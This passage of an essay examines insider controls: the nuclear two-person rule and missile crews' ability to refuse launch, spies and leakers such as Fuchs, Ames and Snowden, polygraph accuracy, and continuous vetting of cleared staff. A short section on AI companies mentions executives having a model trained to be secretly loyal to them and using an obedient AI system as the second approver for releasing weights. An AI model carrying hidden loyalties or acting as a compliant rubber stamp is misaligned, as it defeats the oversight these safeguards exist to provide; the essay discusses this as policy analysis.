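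Wellerstein doubts that this would stop much. He expects someone would find a way around an obviously deranged order to attack everyone. He is more worried about a merely rash order, such as a limited strike during a crisis, that arrives in the correct format over the proper channel. Air Force doctrine from 2015 describes nuclear use as "a political decision and not a military one", which discourages officers from second-guessing it. Pentagon lawyers review the standing war plans in advance, so an order to carry one out would probably look lawful when it arrived.

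The formal chain of command runs from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders and then to the crews. The secretary of defense has no veto, as former Secretary William Perry confirmed to Wellerstein and his colleagues. Perry thought the chairman might try to disobey but could face a court-martial. Blair argued that planners had designed the system to send orders straight from the Pentagon's war room to the launch crews, which would make the senior commanders less critical.

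Officials have tried to add informal checks. In Nixon's last months, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly asked commanders to check any unusual presidential order with him first. That might have worked, but only because officers would have been willing to go outside the formal chain of command.

No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so there is no record of how officers respond to such an order. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had blocked President Trump from the nuclear codes. Nobody has corroborated the story, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*.

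I trust Kehler's account more for a strike ordered without warning than for one ordered at the height of a crisis, when the legal arguments would be less clear and the pressure to comply much stronger.

### When reliable people fail together

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. They eventually implicated more than 90 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, and the Air Force removed nine commanders that March.

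All of these officers held certifications meant for people of the highest integrity, and all had a duty to report colleagues whose conduct raised doubts, but hardly anyone did. Many seem to have seen the cheating as a way to survive a system in which anything less than a perfect score could hurt their careers.

The cheating scandal at Malmstrom exposed the two-person rule's assumption that the two officers act independently. If each officer has a one in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong, and they act independently, the chance that both do it is one in a million. But officers who share a workplace, a commander and a grievance are not independent, and at Malmstrom they cheated together. A second person therefore adds less protection than the multiplication suggests. Cheating on a test is far less serious than stealing a warhead, however, so the scandal doesn't show that an unauthorized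 launch was likely.

Fear of a commander can have the same effect. KOWB's *2 Nuke Commanders Fired Including at F.E. Warren* reports that fumes from building work made both officers of a launch crew at Minot, North Dakota, feel ill. They stayed at their post because they believed their commander would punish them for leaving, and they later went to the hospital. Officers too afraid of their commander to leave toxic air might also be too afraid to defy a launch order.

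Reviews that the secretary of defense ordered in 2014 found problems in the reliability programs themselves. According to GAO, the programs had become too complex, and inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units focused on passing them instead of on whether their people were reliable. The general who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff had already called the Personnel Reliability Program "overly bureaucratic" in a speech covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew*. He also described the missile crews' morale as "exceedingly good". The services have since simplified their paperwork and changed how inspectors work.

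### Do many hands make a check?

Either officer in a Minuteman launch center can block that center's launch vote by refusing. But a squadron has five launch centers, and votes from any two are enough to launch its missiles. Stopping a launch by refusal therefore takes at least four officers, each in a different center.

The table shows how much this matters, if each of the ten officers on duty refuses independently and a single refusal silences a crew.

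| Chance that each officer refuses | Chance that a given crew does not vote | Chance that the squadron does not launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 51% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |

If screening cut each officer's chance of refusing from 30 to 10 percent, as in the earlier illustration with engineers, the chance of stopping a launch would fall from 20 percent to under 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but missile crews are in a weaker position than the engineers because planners arranged their replacements in advance. They built spare capsules in case an attack destroyed some, and the spares work just as well when crews refuse. The United States also has an airborne launch system as a backup, eight other Minuteman squadrons, submarines and bombers.

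Selection probably lowers the chance of refusal further. People who couldn't turn the key mostly don't volunteer, a "positive attitude" is a condition of entry, and Hering's fate is a warning to anyone with doubts. Wellerstein points out that the military checks the mental fitness of everyone who handles the weapons, but apparently nobody checks the president's.

Still, because a launch requires people to carry it out, they might refuse. Suppose an order arrived when there was no crisis in the news. Officers in all five capsules would have the same reason to doubt it. If that raised each officer's chance of refusing from 10 to 50 percent, the squadron would more likely than not fail to launch. A president planning something outrageous could not rule out such a failure, and might be more careful.

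### Applying the rule to AI companies

Some writers want AI companies to adopt similar rules for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Forethought recommends that companies require several people to approve access to any version without safeguards, split development between teams, and have more than one person review all the code. Staff would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies in several places, so they could later tell if anyone had altered the model.

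The nuclear two-person rule constrains the crews but not the president. Forethought considers senior executives the most dangerous insiders, because they could demand special access or have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them. Its proposed controls would therefore have to constrain the chief executive too. Unlike a missile officer, an engineer asked to approve a release of model weights would have time to ask what it was for and, ideally, the right to refuse if the reason was bad. Requiring this approval would give little protection if the executive could choose a compliant colleague or an obedient AI system as the second person.

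Such rules would be harder to run in an AI company than in a missile field. Technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research, and any of those runs could produce a version without safeguards. Requiring a second approval each time would slow the work, and people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. Executives could also abolish the rules, although Forethought argues that this becomes harder once the rules are well established and staff understand the reasons for them.

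## Spies and leakers who held clearances

One person with a clearance can usually give away a secret alone, whereas launching a missile without authority would take several people. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs and Aldrich Ames hoped nobody would find out, but leakers such as Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden wanted the public to know. Vetting has a poor record against both, partly because spies and leakers are so rare among cleared people.

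Since 2012, US policy has classed both spies and leakers as insider threats. Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of government secrecy, objected in the Press Herald that "they are not the same", because some classified information should be public. The difference also matters for a staff veto, since a leaker may be trying to stop a project, while a spy usually has reason to let it continue.

### Three spies at Los Alamos

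Fuchs, a German physicist, had been "an anti-Nazi agitator and Communist" before he fled to Britain in 1933, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. Drawing on released files from MI5, the British security service, Reynolds (2003) reported in *How atom spy slipped security net* that MI5 had information from Germany about his Communist Party membership but never investigated him properly.

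Britain's atomic bomb project needed Klaus Fuchs because most competent theoreticians already had important work, according to Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls as saying that officials at first told him not to explain the job to Fuchs. Fuchs started in May 1941, several months before he received full clearance, according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*. He later confessed to spying for the Soviet Union from 1942. He went to the United States in 1943 and to Los Alamos the next year, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk.

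Vannevar Bush thought a physicist of doubtful loyalty might be safer inside the project than outside it. That approach failed badly with Klaus Fuchs, because a secrecy oath did not restrain him and nobody watched him closely.

Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard physicist when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, so he had very little past to investigate. He came to fear an American monopoly on the bomb, and that autumn he offered the Soviets what he knew. The Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago, raised similar worries about the postwar world, but it went to their own government.

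Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, an Army machinist and member of the Young Communist League, in late 1944. Compartmentalization probably limited the damage Greenglass could do, since he mainly knew about the parts his workshop made and could supply only crude sketches. It limited Fuchs and Hall much less, because as scientists they benefited from the laboratory's open internal discussions.

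The Soviets also compartmentalized their spies, and Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other. But in June 1945 Soviet intelligence broke this separation by sending Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, to collect material from Greenglass as well. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) recounts how codebreakers later identified Fuchs from Soviet signals traffic. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes how an interrogator confronted him in December 1949 and got a confession a month later. The FBI then found Gold, who led it to Greenglass.

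The same traffic pointed to Hall, who denied everything when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never charged him, apparently because it did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court.

### Aldrich Ames

In September 1983 the CIA put Ames in charge of the branch that checked its Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. The job gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes many warnings already in his record. He had left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. After a traffic accident in Mexico City he was too drunk to answer the police. He had failed to report a romance with a Colombian diplomat, whom he later married. The managers who chose him for the job did not know about his drinking in Mexico, although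 a supervisor there had reported it to headquarters.

A divorce left Ames in debt. On April 16, 1985, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a note offering information and asking for $50,000. He had planned to do it once, but two months later he handed over documents identifying more than ten important sources. He had carried the documents out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing the CIA no longer checked employees' packages. The Soviet authorities executed several of the people he betrayed.

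In May 1986 Ames took his first polygraph test in ten years. He reacted to a question about whether a foreign intelligence service had approached him, and said he worried the Soviets might do so at his next posting. The examiner accepted this explanation. Ames passed again in 1991, despite some signs of deception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). He bought a $540,000 house in cash on a salary of less than $70,000, and told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994, after he had received about $2.5 million.

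In January 1986, the CIA responded to its losses by telling only a few employees about new Soviet sources. Those sources seemed to survive. The tighter compartments may have protected them, but Ames had also left the branch for language training three months earlier, so the cause is uncertain. Some officials later took the lull in losses as a sign that the problem had gone away.

Meanwhile, the search for a traitor repeatedly led to innocent people. In 1988 the only investigator assigned to the losses began a year-long inquiry into an employee who had struggled with polygraphs and was spending far more than his salary. The money came from his wife's inheritance. A check on 90 people in one CIA office produced 10 suspects, and the investigator reported that "there are so many problem personalities...that no one stands out". The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*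 describes careers blighted "on mere suspicion" in the hunt for traitors.

Removing an unsuitable employee could also backfire. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981, told him about its sources in Moscow, and fired him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. Howard took revenge by selling what he knew to the KGB. Groves had worried about this kind of retaliation when he hesitated to remove suspect staff from the Manhattan Project.

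### Ana Montes

Cuba recruited Montes before she had any secrets to give. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how a fellow graduate student, Marta Velazquez, introduced her to Cuban intelligence. In March 1985 the two women traveled secretly to Cuba, where their trainers gave them practice polygraph tests. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency and became its leading analyst on Cuba.

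Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, opposed US policy in Latin America and acted out of conviction, not for money, so she had no unexplained wealth for anyone to notice. She mostly memorized documents at work and typed them up at home. A colleague voiced suspicions in 1996, but the agency's investigator interviewed her and found no reason to continue. He remembered her in 2000, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her on September 21, 2001, sooner than it had planned, because it feared she would pass on plans for the US response to the September 11 attacks.

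### What the Defense Department's studies found

Researchers for the Defense Department have used public sources to study American spies since the 1980s. The first study, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people. Herbig later counted 209, about two-thirds of whom held a clearance when they began spying.

| When they began | People | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown |
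| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 |

Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. This group grew partly because Herbig also counts offenses such as illegal exports of military technology. She counts leakers too, including Snowden and Chelsea Manning.

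Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) studied 150 cases in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* and concluded that "very few people" seek access to secrets intending to spy. About a quarter of the people in the study had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they tried to spy. For 56 percent, money was the only or the main motive.

At least six of the 150 spies were already spying when officials cleared or re-cleared them. One, James Clark, had been spying for ten years when he lied about his Communist ties and received a Secret clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff wanted agencies to shift effort from applicants to people who had held positions of trust for years, because those people did the most damage.

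Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the spies had shown at least one of the problems listed in the government's clearance guidelines, such as debt or heavy drinking. They warned that these signs cannot predict espionage by themselves, because many cleared people have the same problems and never spy.

The authorities have caught spies early more often than the famous cases suggest. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* examined 148 people and found that 26 percent were stopped before they did any damage and 47 percent by the end of their first year. But these figures include only spies who were caught and publicly named, so the true share caught early must be lower if many spies were never detected.

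### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a panel of scientists, shows why screening has difficulty finding spies when they are rare. The panel imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supports. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails.

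| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of everyone else. There are 999 innocent people for every spy, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is (0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16), or about 1 in 200.

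The strict setting cuts the false alarms to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their access. About 19 of every 20 people who fail are still innocent. To catch 8 spies and wrongly flag no more than 8 other people, the test would need a false alarm rate of 0.08 percent, which is 1/200 of the rate at the sensitive setting.

A second test would help only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In that case, retesting the 1,606 people who failed would leave about 6 spies among some 260 suspects. But someone who failed the first test because of nerves might well fail again. The panel noted that doctors usually follow up a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, and that no such test exists to follow up a polygraph. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

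The real problem may be worse than the example. In the 1990s, about two Americans a year are known to have begun spying, when the Defense Department alone had more than 2 million cleared people. Even if many more were never caught, the share of spies was probably well below 1 in 1,000.

Screening for objectors would be much easier than screening for spies, because objectors may be common. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates would refuse to work on a project, and managers had a test for objectors with the same error rates as the sensitive setting. It would flag 24 of the objectors and about 11 other people. Of the 65 or so who passed, only 6, or 9 percent, would be objectors. In the earlier illustration with 20 engineers, a similar fall in the chance of refusal nearly eliminated the veto, so a test that is nearly useless against spies could still seriously weaken a veto. However, nobody has shown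 that a test can predict refusal this well, and Sakharov's change of mind suggests that it would be difficult.

### Does vetting put spies off?

Defenders of vetting can reply that, besides catching spies, it may deter employees from spying and discourage bad risks from applying. The panel accepted that the polygraph probably has some deterrent value and that it prompts confessions. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. He had an interest in shifting some of the blame to the CIA, but his explanation is plausible because he had gone nine years without a test when he decided to spy.

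It is hard to tell how much vetting deters spying. People whom it deters leave no record, and no government keeps a similar secret workforce unvetted for comparison. A low number of arrests could mean that vetting deters nearly all potential spies or that it misses many of them. A withdrawn application also shows little, because the applicant may be a would-be spy or someone who would rather not discuss a divorce.

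Deterrence also depends on people believing that the polygraph works. That belief can mislead security officers as well as spies, and the panel warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. Congress told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph program in light of the review. Six years after the review, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expansion and abolition among the options.

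### Five leakers

| Leaker | Access | Main motive | Warning signs | How the authorities identified them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | Analyst at RAND with access to the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War | To help end the war | Signed a public letter in 1969 calling for withdrawal | Suspected him at once; a journalist named him within days |
| Mordechai Vanunu, 1986 | Technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona | To expose a secret nuclear arsenal | Left-wing activism, about which security officers questioned him | Learned of his contacts with the press before publication |
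| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | To start a debate about the wars and US diplomacy | Outbursts and visible distress | An online acquaintance reported Manning's confession |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) | To expose mass surveillance | By his own account, doubts he voiced to colleagues | He named himself |
| Jack Teixeira, 2023 | Computer technician in the Air National Guard | Largely to impress online friends | Superiors caught him taking notes on intelligence | Traced his account on the chat service Discord |

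Four of the five objected to something their government was doing. Ellsberg, a former Marine officer, helped plan the Vietnam War as a Pentagon official, but turned against it after two years in Vietnam and a long study of the secret record. Like Sakharov, he would have passed almost any test at the start of his career. Teixeira, the fifth, had no comparable cause. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Concludes Jack Teixeira Security Review, Offers Follow-On Instructions* (2023) describes how he ignored security procedures more and more flagrantly until he posted classified documents online.

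Computer networks had greatly weakened the need-to-know rule by the time of the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira cases. Ellsberg spent months photocopying about 7,000 pages at night. Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents in a few months, including diplomatic cables that had little to do with an analyst's job in Iraq. After that, the government tightened its monitoring of cleared staff, but Snowden and Teixeira, whose technical jobs gave them wide access, still got large amounts of material out.

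After Teixeira's arrest, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of cleared personnel were trustworthy. He was surely right, but a trustworthy majority offers little protection when so many people can read the same files. If only 1 in 100,000 leaked each year, a network open to 500,000 people would still average five leakers annually.

Even staff who are easy to replace can leak important documents. The Army could easily have replaced Manning with another analyst, so a resignation would have changed nothing, but the documents mattered to outsiders regardless of who supplied them.

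### What outsiders did with the secrets

The *New York Times* began publishing Ellsberg's documents, the Pentagon Papers, on June 13, 1971. The government won a temporary court order against further publication, but the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on June 30. The papers revealed years of official deception about the war, but they stopped in 1968, before President Nixon took office. Nixon was already withdrawing troops when the papers were published, and American forces kept fighting until the ceasefire of January 1973.

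Nixon's reaction, which Ellsberg could hardly have planned on, may have mattered more than the papers themselves. Nixon's aides set up a secret unit to deal with leaks. It burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and two of its organizers later helped plan the Watergate break-in. Revelations of government misconduct led a judge to dismiss the charges against Ellsberg in May 1973. Watergate had also weakened Nixon, which helped Congress vote that summer to cut off money for combat in Indochina.

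Vanunu gave the *Sunday Times* of London photographs from inside the underground plant that separated plutonium for Israel's weapons. The newspaper published them on October 5, 1986, and experts sharply raised their estimates of the Israeli arsenal, to between 100 and 200 warheads. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel continued its nuclear program and still refused to confirm that it had one. The United States, the country with the most influence over Israel, had known about the program for years and did not use the disclosure to press Israel to end it.

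Snowden's disclosures changed policy most directly. The first story, on June 5, 2013, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Civil liberties groups could now show that the program covered their own calls. Being unable to show this had been a serious obstacle to suing. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government cited did not authorize the program. The relevant section of that law was about to expire unless Congress renewed it. In June Congress passed a replacement that ended the NSA's bulk collection, and the agency shut the program down that November. Technology companies also encrypted more of their traffic, partly to reassure foreign customers.

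A leak could in principle help staff veto a project by revealing to engineers in separate compartments what they were building together. But no known staff walkout followed any of these three disclosures, and the changes after Snowden's came from judges, legislators and companies. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but in 2018 and 2024 it renewed the agency's power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, a practice Snowden had also exposed.

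## Continuous vetting and AI-assisted monitoring of cleared staff

After Chelsea Manning's leak in 2010, the US government began watching cleared people more closely. It now runs automated checks on their police, financial and travel records for as long as they hold a clearance, and it records what they do on classified networks. These systems look for debts, crimes and stolen files. There is no public evidence that they can identify people who would refuse to work on a project. But since 2025, the FBI has reportedly asked staff during polygraph tests whether they had criticized its director, and President Trump has suspended clearances at a company because of one executive's past.

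### The end of the five- and ten-year check

In October 2011 President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which required every agency with a classified network to set up an insider threat program. It also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write minimum standards that bind the whole executive branch.

A separate reform that began in 2018, Trusted Workforce 2.0, changed record checks. Investigators used to re-examine people with Secret clearances every ten years and people with Top Secret clearances every five, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Someone who fell into debt a year after a review could therefore go years without another check.

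The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most background investigations, had enrolled about 3.6 million people in continuous vetting by 2021. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts the number at about 4.18 million for fiscal 2025. The agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform.

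The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) lists seven kinds of data that the automated checks draw on: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit reports and commercial public records. People consent when they sign the application form. They can opt out later, but their agency then can't renew their eligibility.

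In 2020 the automated checks did not cover social media, although investigators could read public posts during a background investigation. A year later DCSA was considering adding social media activity and links to extremist behavior, according to Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021). This would matter a good deal for objectors, because an engineer who has privately decided to refuse might well say something online, even though the decision would not show up in a credit report.

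### How an alert becomes a decision

DCSA's *NBIS CV One Sheet* (2022) describes four steps in continuous vetting. A database match produces an alert, and DCSA staff assess whether it is valid and serious enough to pursue. If so, investigators gather facts. An adjudicator then upholds, suspends or revokes the person's clearance. Under the rules ODNI describes, officials may not act on an alert alone and must confirm that the record belongs to the right person.

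Alerts are fairly common. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, calculates that in late 2025 the system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a project with 20 engineers would get roughly one a year. Most of these alerts probably concern money or minor offenses, and they give a manager no reason to think the engineer objects to the work.

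DCSA has had trouble keeping up. Overbaugh told Congress in *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026) that the agency's inventory of initial investigations fell to a record low of about 100,000 in January 2026. It then started growing again, partly because the number of alerts awaiting investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The supplement puts the total for that quarter at more than 152,000 cases, but the council's main report puts it at 121,000.

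The backlog can hurt people whom nobody has found unfit. According to ExecutiveGov, contractors complained in 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programs. These employees presumably have no right to a written explanation or an appeal, because an open alert is not a revocation. An official could sideline an objector by leaving an alert open, though there is no evidence that anyone has done this.

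The council rated the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor" in mid-2026. Only 78 percent of the whole vetted workforce was enrolled, and agencies aren't due to enroll everyone until September 2028. Most of the people not yet enrolled are in jobs without access to secrets.

The supporting computer system has been the biggest failure. The Pentagon began building the National Background Investigation Services in 2016, after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people, and expected to finish in 2019. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones by 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department now aims to finish development in fiscal 2027, but GAO still considers the schedule unreliable.

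### Faster clearances and easier replacement

The reform may weaken a staff veto more by making staff faster to replace than by detecting objectors. DCSA's initial investigations for the most sensitive jobs took an average of 157 days in summer 2025 and 67 days by spring 2026. Both averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases; including them raises the 2026 average to 82 days. GAO found that many of the government's earlier speed statistics were wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

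The delay has nearly disappeared for people who already hold a clearance. Moving a vetted worker to a new organization within the Pentagon took about two days in the same quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. If five engineers refuse, vetting will hardly slow the transfer of five others with the right skills from elsewhere in the department.

### What officials can see on classified networks

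Continuous vetting uses records from outside work. User-activity monitoring covers what people do on the job. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a bulletin from the task force that Obama created, gives the official definition: the technical means to log what a person does, at any moment, on every device that can reach government information. Agencies need five capabilities at a minimum:

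- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications, including email and chat
- capturing screens
- tracking files even after someone renames or moves them
- linking all of this to a specific user.

Agencies are then supposed to run the data through software that looks for unusual behavior. ODNI's *Minimum Standards revision* (2021) also calls for signed agreements from all cleared employees and for banners warning them that the networks are monitored.

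Monitoring has been incomplete, even in nuclear weapons work. More than a decade after Obama's order, GAO found that the Energy Department, which oversees the weapons laboratories, was not monitoring user activity on all its classified networks (Defense One, 2023).

Two engineers who use a classified chat system to discuss a joint refusal should assume that someone else can read their messages. Obama's order forbids insider threat programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. This exemption doesn't cover a plan to resign together, because the plan is not a disclosure. The order also creates no rights that an employee could enforce in court.

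The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) offers somewhat broader protection. It advises agencies not to collect or keep information that relates "solely to constitutionally protected activities", such as speech or religion, and to consider requiring human review before a decision harms someone. But these are best practices, not minimum standards. An agency could also argue that messages about stopping a weapons project relate to security as well as speech.

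### What AI does now

In June 2026, DCSA officials said AI was cutting background checks from months to hours, though the claim applies only to parts of the process. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" and then passing the results to a human. Full investigations for the most sensitive jobs still averaged 82 days.

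DCSA promises in its 2026 strategic plan that people will own every decision about trust. That promise is hard to reconcile with its eVetting service, which according to the council "automates the adjudication of less complex cases" and spares agencies a manual review. By mid-2026, 39 of the 68 agencies that the council wants to use eVetting had adopted it. Automatic approval of clean files would pose little risk to objectors, since someone with nothing on record would pass either way.

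DCSA also wants to use AI to spot insider threats. James Shappell, who directs its insider threat center, said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that the agency was combining its data with two existing assessment tools, one for workplace violence and one for terrorist radicalization. Neither tool is meant to measure willingness to refuse an assignment.

The Pentagon is extending automated vetting to university researchers it funds, most of whom do unclassified work. In January 2026 it ordered officials to look for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities". *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* justifies this as a way to stop foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) An inspector general had found that the Pentagon had not asked for enough staff to check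 more than 27,000 research awards, which just two people were overseeing, according to C4ISRNET (2026). About 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions the inspector general sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic ties.

The gap is real, but earlier attempts to fill it with AI have gone wrong. A House committee used AI tools for a 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors. It also misidentified a paper that cited US military research as one the US military had funded. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that human investigators made the same kinds of mistake under the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of scientists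 and then dropped nearly all the charges.

The Pentagon will not disclose what criteria its new tools use or how it weighs them. In August 2026 it ordered universities to audit their foreign ties, and a higher-education group objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, according to Fortune (2026).

### How accurate is insider-threat detection?

Most published error rates come from artificial data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division created a widely used set of test data by simulating the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of employees at an imaginary company. They added a few insiders whose actions were scripted. In one script, an employee who has never worked late starts logging in after hours, copies files to a removable drive, uploads them to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company.

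Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood reported in 2020 that their system caught up to 85 percent of the insiders in this data while wrongly flagging 0.78 percent of normal users. At those rates, in the earlier polygraph example of 10,000 employees and 10 spies, it would flag 8 or 9 spies and about 78 innocent people. That is far better than the polygraph, but roughly nine in ten of those flagged would still be innocent.

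Le and colleagues trained their system on examples of known insiders. Tuor and colleagues tried the harder task of finding insiders without labeled examples, using a version of the data with 4,000 employees and only 5 insiders. In their 2017 results, malicious activity ranked on average in the 95.5th percentile for suspicion, so an analyst working down the list would have to review about 4.5 percent of all activity to reach a typical case.

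Performance in a real workplace would probably be worse. Employees change jobs, work late before deadlines and copy files for good reasons, and spies adapt. Ana Montes, who mostly memorized documents for Cuba instead of copying them, would have left little for such a system to find. In one version of the CERT data, 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious, a far higher share than any agency is likely to have. The US government doesn't appear to have published comparable error rates for its own networks, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent people it flags.

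None of the scripts involves a conscientious objector. An engineer who is about to refuse may do nothing unusual on a computer before telling their manager.

### Polygraphs and the SentinelOne order

Since early 2025, several agencies have used polygraphs to look for leakers. The Department of Homeland Security tested employees after news of immigration raids leaked, and argued that such leaks endangered its officers. In March 2025, the Pentagon announced leak investigations that could include polygraphs. *The Washington Post* reported that October that the Pentagon had drafted plans for random polygraph tests and stricter nondisclosure agreements covering thousands of people.

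Leaking classified information is usually a crime, so a government has an ordinary security reason to ask about it, but that reason doesn't extend to asking about opinions. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. The FBI declined to comment. If the report is right, the bureau was using a security test to check personal loyalty. The National Research Council's doubts about the polygraph's accuracy apply here too, but such a question can discourage criticism even if the polygraph can't detect lies.

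On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a public memorandum targeting Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him in November 2020 for defending the security of that year's election. The memorandum revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him until officials had reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. It named SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company where Krebs was an executive, as one of those organizations.

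The memorandum accused Krebs of abusing his office to suppress conservative views and of wrongly denying that the 2020 election was stolen. It did not accuse any other SentinelOne employee of wrongdoing. The company said that fewer than ten of its staff held clearances and that it would cooperate with the review. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the case on his own.

The loyalty boards of 1947 examined people one by one, whereas suspending a whole company's clearances gives its managers and staff a reason to want a controversial colleague gone, whatever they think of that person's views. SentinelOne had little to lose because so few of its staff were cleared. A company that depends on classified contracts would be under far more pressure, and might avoid hiring known dissenters.

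### What courts will review

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State, and the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. He lost his job and appealed to the board that hears federal employees' cases. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The justices reasoned that predicting who will protect secrets is a judgment for the executive branch, unless Congress says otherwise.

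In 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. Judges have disagreed ever since about how far the ruling helps someone who says the government revoked their clearance to punish their speech.

In 2025 judges in Washington, DC, took a narrower view of *Egan* in cases about lawyers. Trump had ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had worked for his opponents. In May Judge Beryl Howell struck down the order against Perkins Coie, concluding that *Egan* did not protect a blanket suspension made without assessing individuals. Other judges ruled for three more firms. The government appealed.

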